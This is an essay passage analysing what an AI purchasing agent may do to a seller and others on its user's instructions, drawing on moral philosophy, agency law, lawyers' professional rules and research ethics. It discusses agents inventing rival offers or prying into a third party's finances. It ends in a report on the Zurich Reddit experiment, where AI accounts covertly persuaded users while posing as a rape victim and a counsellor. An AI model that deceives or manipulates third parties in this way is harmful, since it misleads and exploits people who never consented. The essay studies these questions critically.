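Even for soldiers, the case for obedience is contested. Renzo thinks that a legitimate state acting in good faith gives soldiers a real duty to fight, but that the duty not to kill innocent people can outweigh it once they are justifiably confident that the state has made a mistake. *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, a 2023 paper on both philosophers, argues that neither Estlund nor Renzo establishes that soldiers are obligated to obey such a state's orders to fight. Estlund notes in 2025 that his opponents could argue that a duty to obey may be strong enough to make some killing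 permissible, but too weak to do so on the unjust side of a war. If it is this hard to show that a legitimate state's orders can justify killing, the instructions of a woman buying a second-hand bicycle are unlikely to justify what a third party has not agreed to.

Renzo's view does contain some sensible advice. People who take instructions need not investigate every order, but they should look harder when a mistake is more likely or would do more damage. An assistant can pass on "offer £210" without checking, but should at least ask whether there is another seller before following the instruction "Tell him there's another seller."

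### Permissions Dana already has

Dana might have a permission of her own that she can pass on to her agent. Suppose Omar is a crook who takes a £50 deposit and then refuses to return it or hand over the bicycle. Dana could demand her money back, and perhaps even trick him into returning it, as a kind of self-defence. If she could, it is hard to see why her agent couldn't do it for her.

This fits Edlich and Vandieken's account of representation in *Acting on Behalf of Another*. A representative acts on the claims, duties and powers of the person represented, so that person must have them. In one of their examples, Laura insults and pushes a neighbour, Alfred, and her partner Trish apologises for her. Trish can do so on Laura's behalf only if Laura herself has something to apologise for. Similarly, Dana's agent can demand the £50 on her behalf only because it is hers.

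But Dana's instruction seems to add little. Edlich and Vandieken also describe students who see Peter trying to steal Dominique's laptop while she is out of the room. They can tell him to put it back even though she hasn't asked them to. Similarly, a stranger who learned about the £50 could take Dana's side without instructions from her.

If it is permissible to trick the crooked Omar, that is because of what he did. Philosophers call this *forfeiture*, losing a claim through one's own conduct rather than by agreeing to give it up. Ferzan argues that forfeiture is best understood as a negative normative power, which would make it another way people change their own rights by their own acts. Forfeiture has limits. Omar's theft of £50 might permit a trick to recover £50, but not one to get the bicycle for half price, and it permits nothing against Lee.

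If Omar is honest, he has forfeited nothing. If he invented a rival buyer at £290, some people would say that Dana could invent a rival seller in response. They may be right, but her permission to bluff would then come from his bluff, and an agent told to lie only if Omar lies first would need some way of knowing that he had.

### If only the effects matter

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their results are, will think this discussion puts too much weight on who owes what to whom. On this view, Omar's consent matters because people usually know what is good for them, and because they resent being ignored and stop trusting those who ignore them. A lie that does more good than harm is permissible whether or not he agrees to it.

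Applied to the bicycle, this gives mixed results. Suppose each pound is worth *k* times as much to Dana as to Omar, and there is a probability *p* that he responds to the invented seller by telling her to buy the other bicycle, so that neither gains anything. Honest haggling ends at £240, and the lie, if it works, gets the price down to £210. Measured in pounds to Omar, the expected benefits are:

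Honest haggling: 40*k* + 40

Lying: (1 − *p*)(70*k* + 10)

If a pound is worth the same to both of them (*k* = 1), honesty and a successful lie both give 80, so lying is worse if there is any chance of losing the sale. If Omar is the needier one and *k* is ½, honesty gives 60 and a successful lie gives 45. But if *k* is 2, honesty gives 120 and a successful lie gives 150, so lying is better as long as *p* is below one in five.

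A careful consequentialist would also count the effects on other people. If agents often invented rival sellers, owners would stop believing claims about them, and a buyer with a real offer of £210 could no longer use it to bargain. This is a good reason for a general rule against the lie, even when *k* is 2.

Dana's instruction plays no part in the consequentialist calculation, because it doesn't change how much the £30 is worth to anyone or how likely Omar is to walk away. So a consequentialist may well permit some lies that the argument from consent rules out, but not because Dana asked for them.

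A Kantian will reply that Omar's complaint doesn't depend on *k*. He objects that somebody tricked him, and the fact that she was poorer than he was doesn't answer that objection. The consequentialist can fairly ask whether the Kantian ban on using people merely as means holds however much is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether it is plausible that *all* such acts are wrong.

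Thomson describes a position between the two, on which a person can have a right that somebody else may infringe if respecting it would have bad enough consequences. The agent could lie to Omar if that were the only way to save a life. Saving the life would justify the lie just as well if Dana had told her agent to be honest.

### What Dana's word can change

Dana's instruction can't take away Omar's existing rights, but it can give him new ones. Thomson gives the example of telling someone, "I hereby give you the power to act for me at next week's auction." That person can now commit you to pay for whatever they bid on. Dana similarly gives her agent the power to commit her to paying £210. Once the agent has made the offer, Omar can accept it and will then have a claim to her money.

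Dana's instruction also puts the agent on her side. A stranger who knew both limits might suggest £240 as a fair price, and might tell Omar, if he asked, that Dana would go up to £280. Her agent may try for £210 without revealing her limit. It may make a low first offer, wait three days before answering, or walk away. It may also take risks with her money that would otherwise be reckless, such as paying the £210 before anyone has seen the bicycle. Dana is entitled to take that risk with her own money, even though it would be foolish.

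| Dana's instruction | What it puts at stake | Is her word enough? |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't tell him I'd pay £280." | Her own privacy | Yes |
| "Start at £180 and walk away if he won't budge." | Her chance of getting the bicycle | Yes. Omar accepted that risk when he advertised. |
| "Pay before anyone has looked at it." | Her money | Yes |
| "Move Thursday's viewing if something better comes up." | Omar's evening as well as hers | Only if Omar has said he is flexible |
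| "Ask Lee whether he's short of money." | Omar's privacy and Lee's time | No. Lee can agree to talk, but can't waive Omar's privacy. |
| "Say another seller wants £210", when there isn't one | Omar's claim not to be deceived | No |
| "Say we'll report it stolen unless he takes £205." | Omar's claim not to be coerced | No |

Some instructions are harder to classify. When Dana says "Don't tell him I'm using an AI agent", she seems to be asking for privacy, but if the agent's silence would mislead Omar about something he minds, she is also asking it to do something that only he can permit.

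Dana's instruction to buy the bicycle "as cheaply as you can" doesn't mention any limits. A woman who tells someone to dispose of her salad as they like doesn't mention any either, but nobody would think she had allowed them to tip it over a neighbour. She didn't need to make an exception for the neighbour, because she couldn't have permitted that anyway. The agent should likewise read Dana's instruction as covering the low offers, silence and patience that are hers to allow. Asking her to confirm before inventing a rival seller wouldn't help, because she isn't the one who would have to agree.

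## What does agency law say about an agent who wrongs a third party on instructions?

Courts have long dealt with people who cheat a stranger because an employer told them to. American judges usually start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. Many courts follow its wording closely, although it isn't a statute.

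By definition, agency begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under her control. The agent then owes her loyalty and care, and can commit her to contracts. The third party is not part of this agreement, but separate rules determine what he can claim from the principal and from the agent.

The rules assume that the agent is a person or an organisation. So suppose for now that Dana sends a human assistant. On her orders, the assistant tells Omar about the invented rival seller and gets the bicycle for £210.

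### Who pays for the lie?

Under section 7.01, an agent who commits a tort that harms a third party is liable to that party, even when acting with the principal's authority. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as deceit or careless injury, that the victim can sue over.) Business Law Today gives the example of someone who negligently causes a car accident while driving on company business. The driver is personally liable to the injured person, whether or not the company is liable too.

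Dana's order does affect who bears the cost in the end. As Saylor Academy explains, an agent normally has to reimburse a principal who has paid damages for the agent's tort, but not if the principal directed it. If Omar recovers £30 from Dana, she can get it back from an assistant who thought of the lie himself, but not from one she told to lie. Omar can claim the £30 in both cases, so on this point the law is consistent with the moral argument that Dana's instruction can't take away what others owe him.

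Omar can only claim for a wrong done to him, though. Under section 7.02, an agent's breach of a duty to the principal doesn't by itself make the agent liable to anyone else. If Dana had told the assistant to pay £240 and the assistant had honestly haggled Omar down to £210, he would have disobeyed her at Omar's expense, but Omar would have no claim.

Inventing a rival seller is probably a tort. In Colorado, for example, a fraud claim requires a fraudulent misstatement of a material fact, justified reliance on it and a resulting loss (*Rocky Mountain Exploration, Inc. v. Davis Graham & Stubbs LLP*, Colorado Supreme Court, 2018). In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a rival offer to push up the rent. Courts are usually more tolerant of a buyer who falsely says "I can't go above £210", because they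 tend to regard such remarks as part of bargaining.

Dana is liable as well. Section 7.03 lists the grounds on which a third party can sue a principal, including these:

- she authorised the conduct or later ratified it (section 7.04);
- she was careless in choosing or supervising the agent (section 7.05);
- the agent is her employee and committed the tort within the scope of the job (section 7.07);
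- the agent had apparent authority, and used it to commit or conceal the tort (section 7.08).

*Apparent authority* is the power that a third party reasonably believes an agent has because of something the principal has said or done. In Open Casebook's example, you tell customers that I will help with the sale of a bicycle, and I lie to them that it is made of vibranium, a fictional metal. You are liable for my fraud. Dana could therefore have to pay for a lie she never asked for, even if she took proper care and so, on Kleingeld's account, hasn't used Omar merely as a means.

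Dana also can't avoid liability by deceiving the assistant first. If he sincerely believes the other seller exists, he commits no fraud by mentioning that seller. But section 7.04 also makes a principal liable for conduct she authorised that would have been a tort if she had done it herself.

The assistant may refuse to lie. Section 8.09 requires agents to comply with *lawful* instructions, so he breaks no duty to Dana by ignoring an unlawful one. She can still end the relationship.

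### An offer of £290

Now suppose the assistant offers £290, although Dana has told him not to go above £280, and Omar accepts. If Dana had led Omar to believe that the assistant could agree any price, she has to pay the £290. If she hadn't, she owes Omar nothing, but the assistant is liable to him.

Under section 6.10, anyone who purports to make a contract for someone else without the power to bind them gives the third party an implied *warranty of authority*. If Dana refuses to buy and Omar can sell the bicycle elsewhere for only £240, the assistant owes Omar the £50 he lost. The assistant is liable even if he honestly misremembered the limit. He is not liable if Dana ratifies the purchase, if he told Omar that he was giving no such warranty, or if Omar knew the assistant lacked authority.

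Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that this rule saves third parties from having to verify an agent's authority and gives agents a reason to stay within it. Rasmusen defends several rules of agency law on similar grounds, arguing that the loss from an unwanted contract should fall on whoever could have avoided it most easily. The assistant could have checked his instructions in a moment, but Omar had never seen them.

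### When the third party does not know who is buying

The Restatement distinguishes principals by what the third party has notice of, meaning what he knows or has reason to know.

| What Omar has notice of | The principal is | Who is bound by the sale, unless they agree otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is buying for Dana | Disclosed | Dana and Omar |
| The assistant is buying for somebody, but Omar doesn't know whom | Unidentified | Dana, Omar and the assistant |
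| Nothing; the assistant seems to be buying for himself | Undisclosed | Dana, Omar and the assistant |

An agent may keep quiet about a principal. Under section 6.11, however, the third party can avoid the contract if the agent falsely denied acting for a principal and the agent or the principal had notice that the third party would not have dealt with that principal.

The Colorado case shows how little protection this gives. A company called RMEI owned a share of some oil and gas leases in North Dakota. It had fallen out with its business partner, Tracker, and had rejected Tracker's offer for the share as too low. Another company, Lario, then bought the share after agreeing to pass three quarters of it to Tracker and not to tell RMEI. Tracker's lawyers drafted the sale documents and removed the metadata that might have revealed their client. Both deals closed the same day, in separate conference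 rooms at the lawyers' offices. Tracker later resold its interests at a substantial premium.

RMEI lost its case against the lawyers. The Colorado Supreme Court held that Tracker was an unidentified principal rather than an undisclosed one, because the contract documents mentioned that Lario had "other investors or partners". The rule about false denials therefore didn't apply. The majority added that the rule wouldn't have helped RMEI anyway. Lario had repeatedly let RMEI believe that Tracker's lawyers were Lario's, but a company can have its own lawyers and still be buying for someone else. Two justices dissented.

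The reasoning behind the rule is that most sellers care about the price and whether they will get paid. Sellers who later regret a deal often do so because they think the real buyer would have paid more. Secrecy can also be useful. A developer buying twenty adjoining plots may need to hide the plan so that the last owner can't demand a much higher price. A seller who cares about the buyer's identity can ask, or insist on a clause excluding hidden buyers.

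English law has sometimes given more protection to people who would have refused to deal with the real buyer. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a London theatre would not admit a man, so he had a friend buy him a first-night ticket. The theatre's managing director turned him away, and the judge held that he had no contract with the theatre, although his friend had apparently said nothing false. But in *Dyster v Randall* (1926), another judge enforced a secret purchase of land by someone the sellers distrusted, because he considered the buyer's identity immaterial. The sale of a second-hand bicycle is probably more like the land sale than the ticket sale.

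All of these rules concern hidden principals, but Usman knew that Robb was selling the keyboard. He didn't know that software was answering for Robb. Likewise, if Dana's software writes to Omar from her account and in her name, he knows who the principal is but is mistaken about the agent. The rule about false denials of a principal doesn't cover this. If Omar asks whether he is talking to Dana and the software falsely says yes, he would have to rely on the general law of misrepresentation and show that the answer mattered to his decision to sell.

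### What Omar never agreed to

Under agency law, a deal hardly ever depends on whether the third party agreed to deal with an agent. Omar may refuse to talk to agents, but if he says nothing about them, his agreement to the sale is enough. This seems sensible for most purposes, since few people selling a bicycle would want to sign a form before a neighbour's daughter could buy it on the neighbour's behalf.

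The duty of loyalty also encourages hard bargaining, since an assistant who told Omar that Dana would go up to £280 would betray her. Omar generally can't undo the sale merely because it was a bad bargain, even if the assistant learned about the rent by honest means and then held out for £205.

These rules also give Omar little help over the question to Lee. The assistant is liable to Omar only if he breaches a legal duty to him, and simply asking a flatmate whether someone is short of cash is unlikely to breach one. Without a breach, the assistant needs no defence, so the general rule that an instruction is no defence probably doesn't help Omar. He may still have a good moral complaint about his privacy, even though no tort corresponds to it.

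### When the agent is software

Under a comment in the Restatement, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. It can't be a legal agent, because it can't hold rights or owe duties. This works tolerably well for contracts. If Dana tells her software to agree to £210 and it does, Dana has agreed to £210. But Omar no longer has a second person to sue, because the software has no money and gives no warranty of authority. If the software offers £290 instead, he has to persuade a court that Dana is bound by its mistake.

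The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter software either. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, which makes them careful. The problem is worse when each victim loses only a little. An AI agent that tricked 100,000 sellers out of £30 each would gain £3 million for its users, and hardly any of the sellers would find it worth going to court.

Riedl and Desai think computer science has neglected third parties because its standard picture of an agent includes only the software and whoever gives it an objective. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they haven't treated disclosing whom the models act for as part of honesty. That omission hardly mattered when people were only talking to chatbots, but it matters to a restaurant if a bot books a table to resell it and nobody turns up. The restaurant might welcome a booking by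 an agent for a real customer, but it needs a way to tell the two apart.

They worry less about ordinary online shopping, where the interfaces programs use to exchange data (APIs) already require payment details and often the buyer's identity. They see the risk in negotiations that happen before any such check. Usman's case fits that description, since he had made the journey before any payment system was involved.

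Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that this infrastructure may control software better than the law controls human agents. An AI agent can't spend more than its card allows, however badly it misinterprets its instructions. But these controls mainly protect the person paying. In their earlier paper, they suggest that a bank can often reverse a payment if the principal believes the agent exceeded its authority. Under section 6.10, Omar could recover his loss from a human agent who exceeded their authority, but if a bank reverses the payment, he may have to bear the loss himself.

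A false statement that nobody ordered is also harder to deal with legally when software makes it. Fraud generally requires someone to know that a statement is false, or at least not to care whether it is true. Suppose the software invents the rival seller without Dana's knowledge, and she has good reason to trust it. She isn't dishonest, and it is doubtful that a program can be. American contract law would probably still let Omar undo the sale, because an innocent misstatement can be grounds for that if it is material, but he would struggle to get damages for fraud.

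He would have a better chance in England. Under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone who induces a contract by a misstatement has to pay damages unless she proves that she believed it on reasonable grounds. If a court treats the software's message as Dana's own statement, her ignorance of the message won't help her, because she can hardly prove that she reasonably believed in a seller she had never heard of.

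The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose another way to deal with AI programs' lack of intentions. As Desai and Riedl describe it, the law would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Desai and Riedl object that this encourages people to attribute human capacities to software, though they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin are ultimately asking which humans should be responsible.

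Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate software agents with human ones. They would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and let engineers find solutions suited to software. They report that Noam Kolt, another legal scholar, also finds that agency law's mechanisms have no simple counterparts among AI agents, but they criticise Kolt for concentrating on harms to principals and saying little about third parties.

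The analogy can also be used against third parties. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he complained to a Canadian tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. Section 7.01 lets an injured person sue the agent as well as the principal, but the airline's argument would have left its customer with a claim against only the chatbot.

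### Building agents that refuse

If penalties can't deter software, its developers could try to build the restraint into it, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). A human employee may refuse a criminal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but a simply loyal AI agent would have no such reason to refuse and could become what they call an "AI henchman". They want agents to refuse to act illegally for their principals, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, and to comply with a broad set of laws that includes core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

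Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. They also propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents, which it could do without granting the agents the rights of a person.

A law-following AI agent would refuse an unlawful instruction, which goes further than section 8.09 requires. That section lets a human agent disobey such an instruction, but he can also obey it and risk paying damages. Riedl and Desai similarly hold that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where that would break the law.

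Whether this would protect Omar depends on how many laws the agent follows. An agent built to refuse only serious crimes might well invent the rival seller. One that refused anything a court might conceivably call a tort would be frustrating to use, since courts disagree about when bargaining talk becomes misrepresentation. Even an agent that obeyed every law could ask Lee about the rent wherever the question is lawful.

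### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill would give consumers' agents some legal duties of their own. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 29 June and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) listed it as pending before the Senate Commerce Committee.

The bill would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers to let people use them through AI agents on the same terms as in person. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) hopes that independent agents could counter the power of platforms by finding users the best deals. Omar might have mixed feelings about this, since he sells to the buyers who would get those deals.

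In the June draft, most of the agent's duties protect the user. The agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must also keep records and show them to the user on request. Users can't waive any of these duties, even by consenting. Unlike section 8.09, the clause about directions doesn't contain the word "lawful". An agent that simply declined to send Omar a lie probably wouldn't violate the clause, but the clause doesn't require it to decline.

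A few provisions could help other people. The agent must act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", and the draft doesn't specify who should benefit from it. "User data" includes information about any specific person, so the limits on sharing it may cover what Lee reveals about Omar in a chat on a large platform. Those limits would stop the agent from selling the information to advertisers, but they allow whatever is reasonably necessary for the service the user requested. Dana requested a cheap bicycle and could argue that knowing about the rent was necessary to get one.

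Platforms could also shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. Users may complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The draft never defines "user", so Omar might qualify as a user of the marketplace, but he would still have to identify a duty that the agent had broken. The draft also sets up a working group to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government, not to private individuals such as Omar.

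Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not settle when an AI agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authorisation. For human agents, the doctrines of apparent authority and the warranty of authority answer these questions.

Other proposals also focus on users. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill as requiring agents to act in users' best interests. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty because developers may steer agents against their users. That danger is real, but a perfectly loyal agent could be worse for Omar than one that a marketplace had secretly paid to treat sellers well.

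Bills about liability are more likely to cover people in his position. Senator Josh Hawley plans one that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

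## What may lawyers, researchers and other professionals do to outsiders for a client?

Professions that act for clients usually have their own rules about outsiders, on top of the civil law, and lawyers have the most detailed ones. The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest organisation of US lawyers, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct. These rules bind lawyers only once a state adopts them, often with changes. The state can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer who breaks its version, even if nobody sues her.

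Suppose Dana, rather extravagantly, hires a lawyer to buy Omar's bicycle.

### A lawyer buys a bicycle

Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer acting for a client may not knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law to a third person", in the wording of the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.1. Truthfulness in statements to others*. She must also reveal a material fact if her silence would help the client commit a crime or fraud, unless the rule on client confidentiality forbids disclosure. Otherwise she generally has no duty to give the other side useful information.

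The rule allows some bluffing or, as Todd writes in a column for the District of Columbia Bar, "permits a degree of guile". According to the official comment, which Kansas Courts reproduce, negotiators do not ordinarily take estimates of price or value, or what a party says it would settle for, as statements of material fact. The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) discusses an ABA committee's example of a prohibited statement, in which an employer's lawyer tells a union that a benefit would cost $100 per employee, knowing that it would cost $20. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* likewise excludes from permitted bluffing any "specific, verifiable false claim", such as a made-up cost figure or non-existent evidence.

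So Dana's lawyer may tell Omar that Dana won't pay more than £210, even though Dana would pay £280, but the lawyer may not invent another seller. Lazenby and Gabriel draw a similar line between a bland denial and an elaborate story. One weakness of the rule is that it relies on what negotiators conventionally believe. Omar may have sold only two bicycles in his life, so he may well believe that £210 is Dana's limit.

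If Omar hires a lawyer too, Rule 4.2 forbids Dana's lawyer from discussing the sale with him unless his lawyer consents, or the law or a court authorises it. Omar's own consent isn't enough. The Missouri Bar's *Can we talk?* considers a lawyer who had routinely talked to the managers of a hospital that had its own lawyers. The rule applied even though the managers had never objected, and it applies even when the represented person starts the conversation. The comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-504.2. Communication with person represented by counsel* explains that the rule protects people who have chosen a lawyer from overreaching by other lawyers and from disclosing information without advice. A lawyer also can't avoid the rule by "closing eyes to the obvious", according to *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 4.2*.

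Omar probably doesn't have a lawyer, and neither does Lee, so Rule 4.3 matters more. When a lawyer deals with an unrepresented person, the rule forbids her to state or imply that she is disinterested. If she knows, or reasonably should know, that the person misunderstands her role, she must make reasonable efforts to correct the misunderstanding. If the person's interests may conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give is to get a lawyer.

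Rule 4.4(a) forbids tactics that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden a third person, and methods of obtaining evidence that violate that person's legal rights. The rule is easy to satisfy. It would allow the question to Lee, which would embarrass Omar but is also meant to save Dana money. It would also allow moving the viewing four times, as long as each change suited Dana.

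Under these rules, Dana's lawyer may ask Lee whether Omar is short of money, provided that asking breaks no law. But if Lee seems to think the lawyer is a concerned friend, the lawyer has to explain that she works for the buyer, which would often end the conversation.

A lawyer can't escape the rules by having someone else speak for her, because Rule 8.4(a) forbids breaking them "through the acts of another". Under Rule 5.3, she is responsible for a non-lawyer's conduct if she ordered or knowingly ratified it. A supervising lawyer is also responsible if she learned of the conduct in time to prevent the harm and did nothing. In 2012 the ABA changed the word "assistants" in Rule 5.3's title to "assistance", and its 2024 opinion on generative AI applies lawyers' supervisory duties to their use of AI tools.

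Clients may talk to each other directly, within limits. Texas has its own version of Rule 4.2, and the comment in the University of Houston Law Center's *Non-Client Relationships* covers messages that one client formally sends to another but that are in substance the lawyer's, because the lawyer devised and controls their content. By the same reasoning, a text that Dana's software writes and sends under Dana's name is not simply a text from Dana.

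| Model Rule | What Dana's lawyer must do | Whose agreement can change that? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Keep Dana's secrets, including her £280 limit | Dana's |
| 4.1 | Tell no knowing lies about material facts | Not Dana's. If Omar agreed to a game of bluff, he might no longer take her claims as fact. |
| 4.2 | Stay away from Omar if he has a lawyer | Omar's lawyer's |
| 4.3 | Correct misunderstandings about her role | Nobody's, though an explanation is enough to comply |
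| 4.4(a) | Impose no pointless burdens and violate no legal rights to get evidence | Omar's or Lee's, where the right is theirs to waive |
| 5.3, 8.4(a) | Not use other people to break the rules | Nobody's |

Dana can waive only the rule that protects Dana. This fits the argument that a person's consent releases others only from duties owed to that person. But Rule 4.2 goes further, because it protects Omar even from conversations he wants to have.

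### Can a role make it right?

These rules still let lawyers do things that would look bad if anyone else did them. A lawyer may cross-examine a truthful witness to make her seem unreliable, or help a client avoid paying a debt he really owes by arguing that the creditor sued too late. The historian Thomas Macaulay asked whether it was right for a man in a wig to do for a guinea what he would otherwise think it "wicked and infamous to do for an empire".

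*Role morality* is the view that a professional role can permit or require acts that would be wrong outside it. Charles Fried defended a version of it in *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976). In a tribute to Fried, Kennedy (2025) recalls that he compared the lawyer to a "special purpose friend" and held that people may reserve some of their concern for whomever they choose. On his view, just as people may spend an evening helping a friend when a stranger needs help more, lawyers may devote themselves to their clients' interests even if someone else has the better cause.

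The obvious objection is that friends don't charge for their help. William Simon, another legal scholar, replied that Fried had described prostitution. Even if the analogy were perfect, it wouldn't help Dana much, because a friend may spend a Saturday looking for a cheap bicycle for her but may not lie to Omar to get it. Fried accepted a similar limit. He thought that a lawyer may use an unjust law for a client's benefit but may not personally lie to people or humiliate them.

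Richard Wasserstrom had made the case against lawyers a year earlier, considering the charge that their role makes them "at best systematically amoral" towards everyone except the client (quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 25*). He worried about the lawyer's "required indifference" to matters that would carry obvious moral weight elsewhere (quoted in Lee, *Roles and Moral Irrelevance*). He thought this indifference was easier to defend in criminal cases, where the client may go to prison, than in the rest of a lawyer's work.

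In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) examines the arguments that lawyers, politicians and business people use to defend rough tactics. The central puzzle, which he calls the problem of *hired hands*, is how a professional can be obliged to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for herself.

Applbaum imagines two countries. In Badland, everyone is selfish and cheats everyone else. People in Roland have the same selfish motives, but each appoints a trustee to pursue their interests and serves as a trustee for someone else. The same people get cheated in the same ways, yet everyone in Roland is proud of being a faithful professional. A marketplace where every buyer and seller has a loyal AI agent would resemble Roland, except that the users wouldn't serve as trustees themselves.

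Applbaum considers several ways a role might seem to permit acts that would otherwise be wrong, and concludes that institutions and roles ordinarily "cannot mint moral permissions" for such acts.

Professionals may say that they are advocating, not lying. A developer might likewise say that an agent is "anchoring" the price when it invents a £210 offer. Applbaum replies that the old description remains true alongside the new one. In the developer's example, somebody has still caused Omar to believe in a seller who doesn't exist.

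They may also say that everyone expects such tactics, but expecting something isn't consenting to it, as Dougherty also observed about common frauds. Or they may say that if Dana's agent doesn't trick Omar, another buyer's agent will, so he will lose £30 anyway. That isn't much of a justification unless refusing to trick him would lead to something worse.

The argument Applbaum takes most seriously is that fair play requires people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme to accept their share of its burdens. If Omar had been benefiting willingly from a custom of inventing rival offers, he would have a weaker complaint when a buyer invented one to mislead him. Applbaum thinks this argument can justify some deceptive tactics, but only under strict conditions. An honest seller who has put up one advert hasn't benefited from anybody's lies, so it is hard to see what he owes in return.

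None of this makes roles meaningless, since a lawyer may still do for Dana whatever Dana could rightly do for herself.

### Where is the judge?

Lawyers have a further defence based on the legal system as a whole. Its usual form, which Zipursky (2010) sets out in a review of Daniel Markovits's book *A Modern Legal Ethics*, is that vigorous partisan advocacy may look unjust in a particular case but produces more justice in the long run than any other system. Each lawyer argues only one side, and a judge or jury hears both.

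Applbaum thinks defenders of such arguments face a factual challenge, to show how partisan behaviour leads to good results, and a conceptual one, to explain why a good system gives each participant permission to do what the system allows. A competitive market in ideas may be good, for example, but that doesn't justify spreading claims one knows to be false.

In *The Adversary System Excuse* (1983), David Luban argued that the adversary system can excuse the harm lawyers do for clients only to the extent that the system itself is justified. He thought it was well justified in criminal trials, where it protects individuals against the state, but much less so in civil cases. There, he could defend it only as no worse than the alternatives and hard to replace, which he thought was too weak to excuse serious wrongs to other people.

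Zipursky reports that Markovits also rejects the usual defence. In *A Modern Legal Ethics*, Markovits writes that "lawyers lie and cheat", though he treats their partisanship as part of a division of labour between lawyer and judge.

The bicycle sale has no such division of labour. Omar himself has to think of asking for the name of the seller who wanted £210, which a lawyer could demand for him in court, and he may worry about losing the buyer if he sounds suspicious. No judge will decide whether £210 is a fair price. The marketplace's terms of service are shared rules of a sort, but they have little in common with rules of evidence.

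Competition is probably the best substitute for a judge. If Dana's agent offers too little, Omar can wait for another buyer, so perhaps each agent can pursue its own user's interest and let the market set the price. This is a decent defence of making low offers and keeping Dana's limit private. It doesn't justify lying about another seller, because competition protects Omar only if he knows roughly what similar bicycles cost, and the lie gives him a false price.

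The comparison with a court is better if Omar has his own AI agent. His agent could ask for a link to the £210 bicycle and check whether the advert existed, without awkwardness. It would be something like opposing counsel, but there would still be no judge, and a seller with a much weaker agent might be little better off than one with none. Most importantly, Omar would need to have chosen to use an agent, and Dana's agent can't assume he has one just because she does.

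### Testing people who have not agreed

Researchers do things to people to gain knowledge, often for the benefit of future patients or the public. They can't usually claim to be one side in a fair contest. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott traces the demand for consent partly to Nazi experiments on prisoners. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges wrote after trying some of the doctors involved, begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent.

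Modern research ethics allows exceptions to the need for consent, but researchers can't grant them on their own. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation, an independent ethics board may waive consent only if the research involves no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and won't adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must also give the subjects more information afterwards.

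Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView who didn't know they were in an experiment. People on this Reddit forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to anyone whose argument changes their mind.

According to the team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from up to 100 of their recent posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model the team had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system produced 16 possible replies and used an AI judge to pick the best in a knockout tournament.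 It then waited between 10 minutes and three hours before posting, about 15 minutes on average.

The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic replies 17%, and those in the forum's own style 9%. Human comments that replied directly to a post succeeded just under 3% of the time. These figures need some caution, because the team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it commented on, leaving out those that had since been deleted. The 95% confidence intervals for the personalised and generic replies (13–25% and 12–23%) overlap almost entirely, so profiling people, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, made no clear difference to the result.

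The accounts also told stories about themselves. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). These weren't isolated slips. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators later released, and found that the AI claimed some social, professional or personal identity in 43% of them. (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a higher total of 1,783 comments.)

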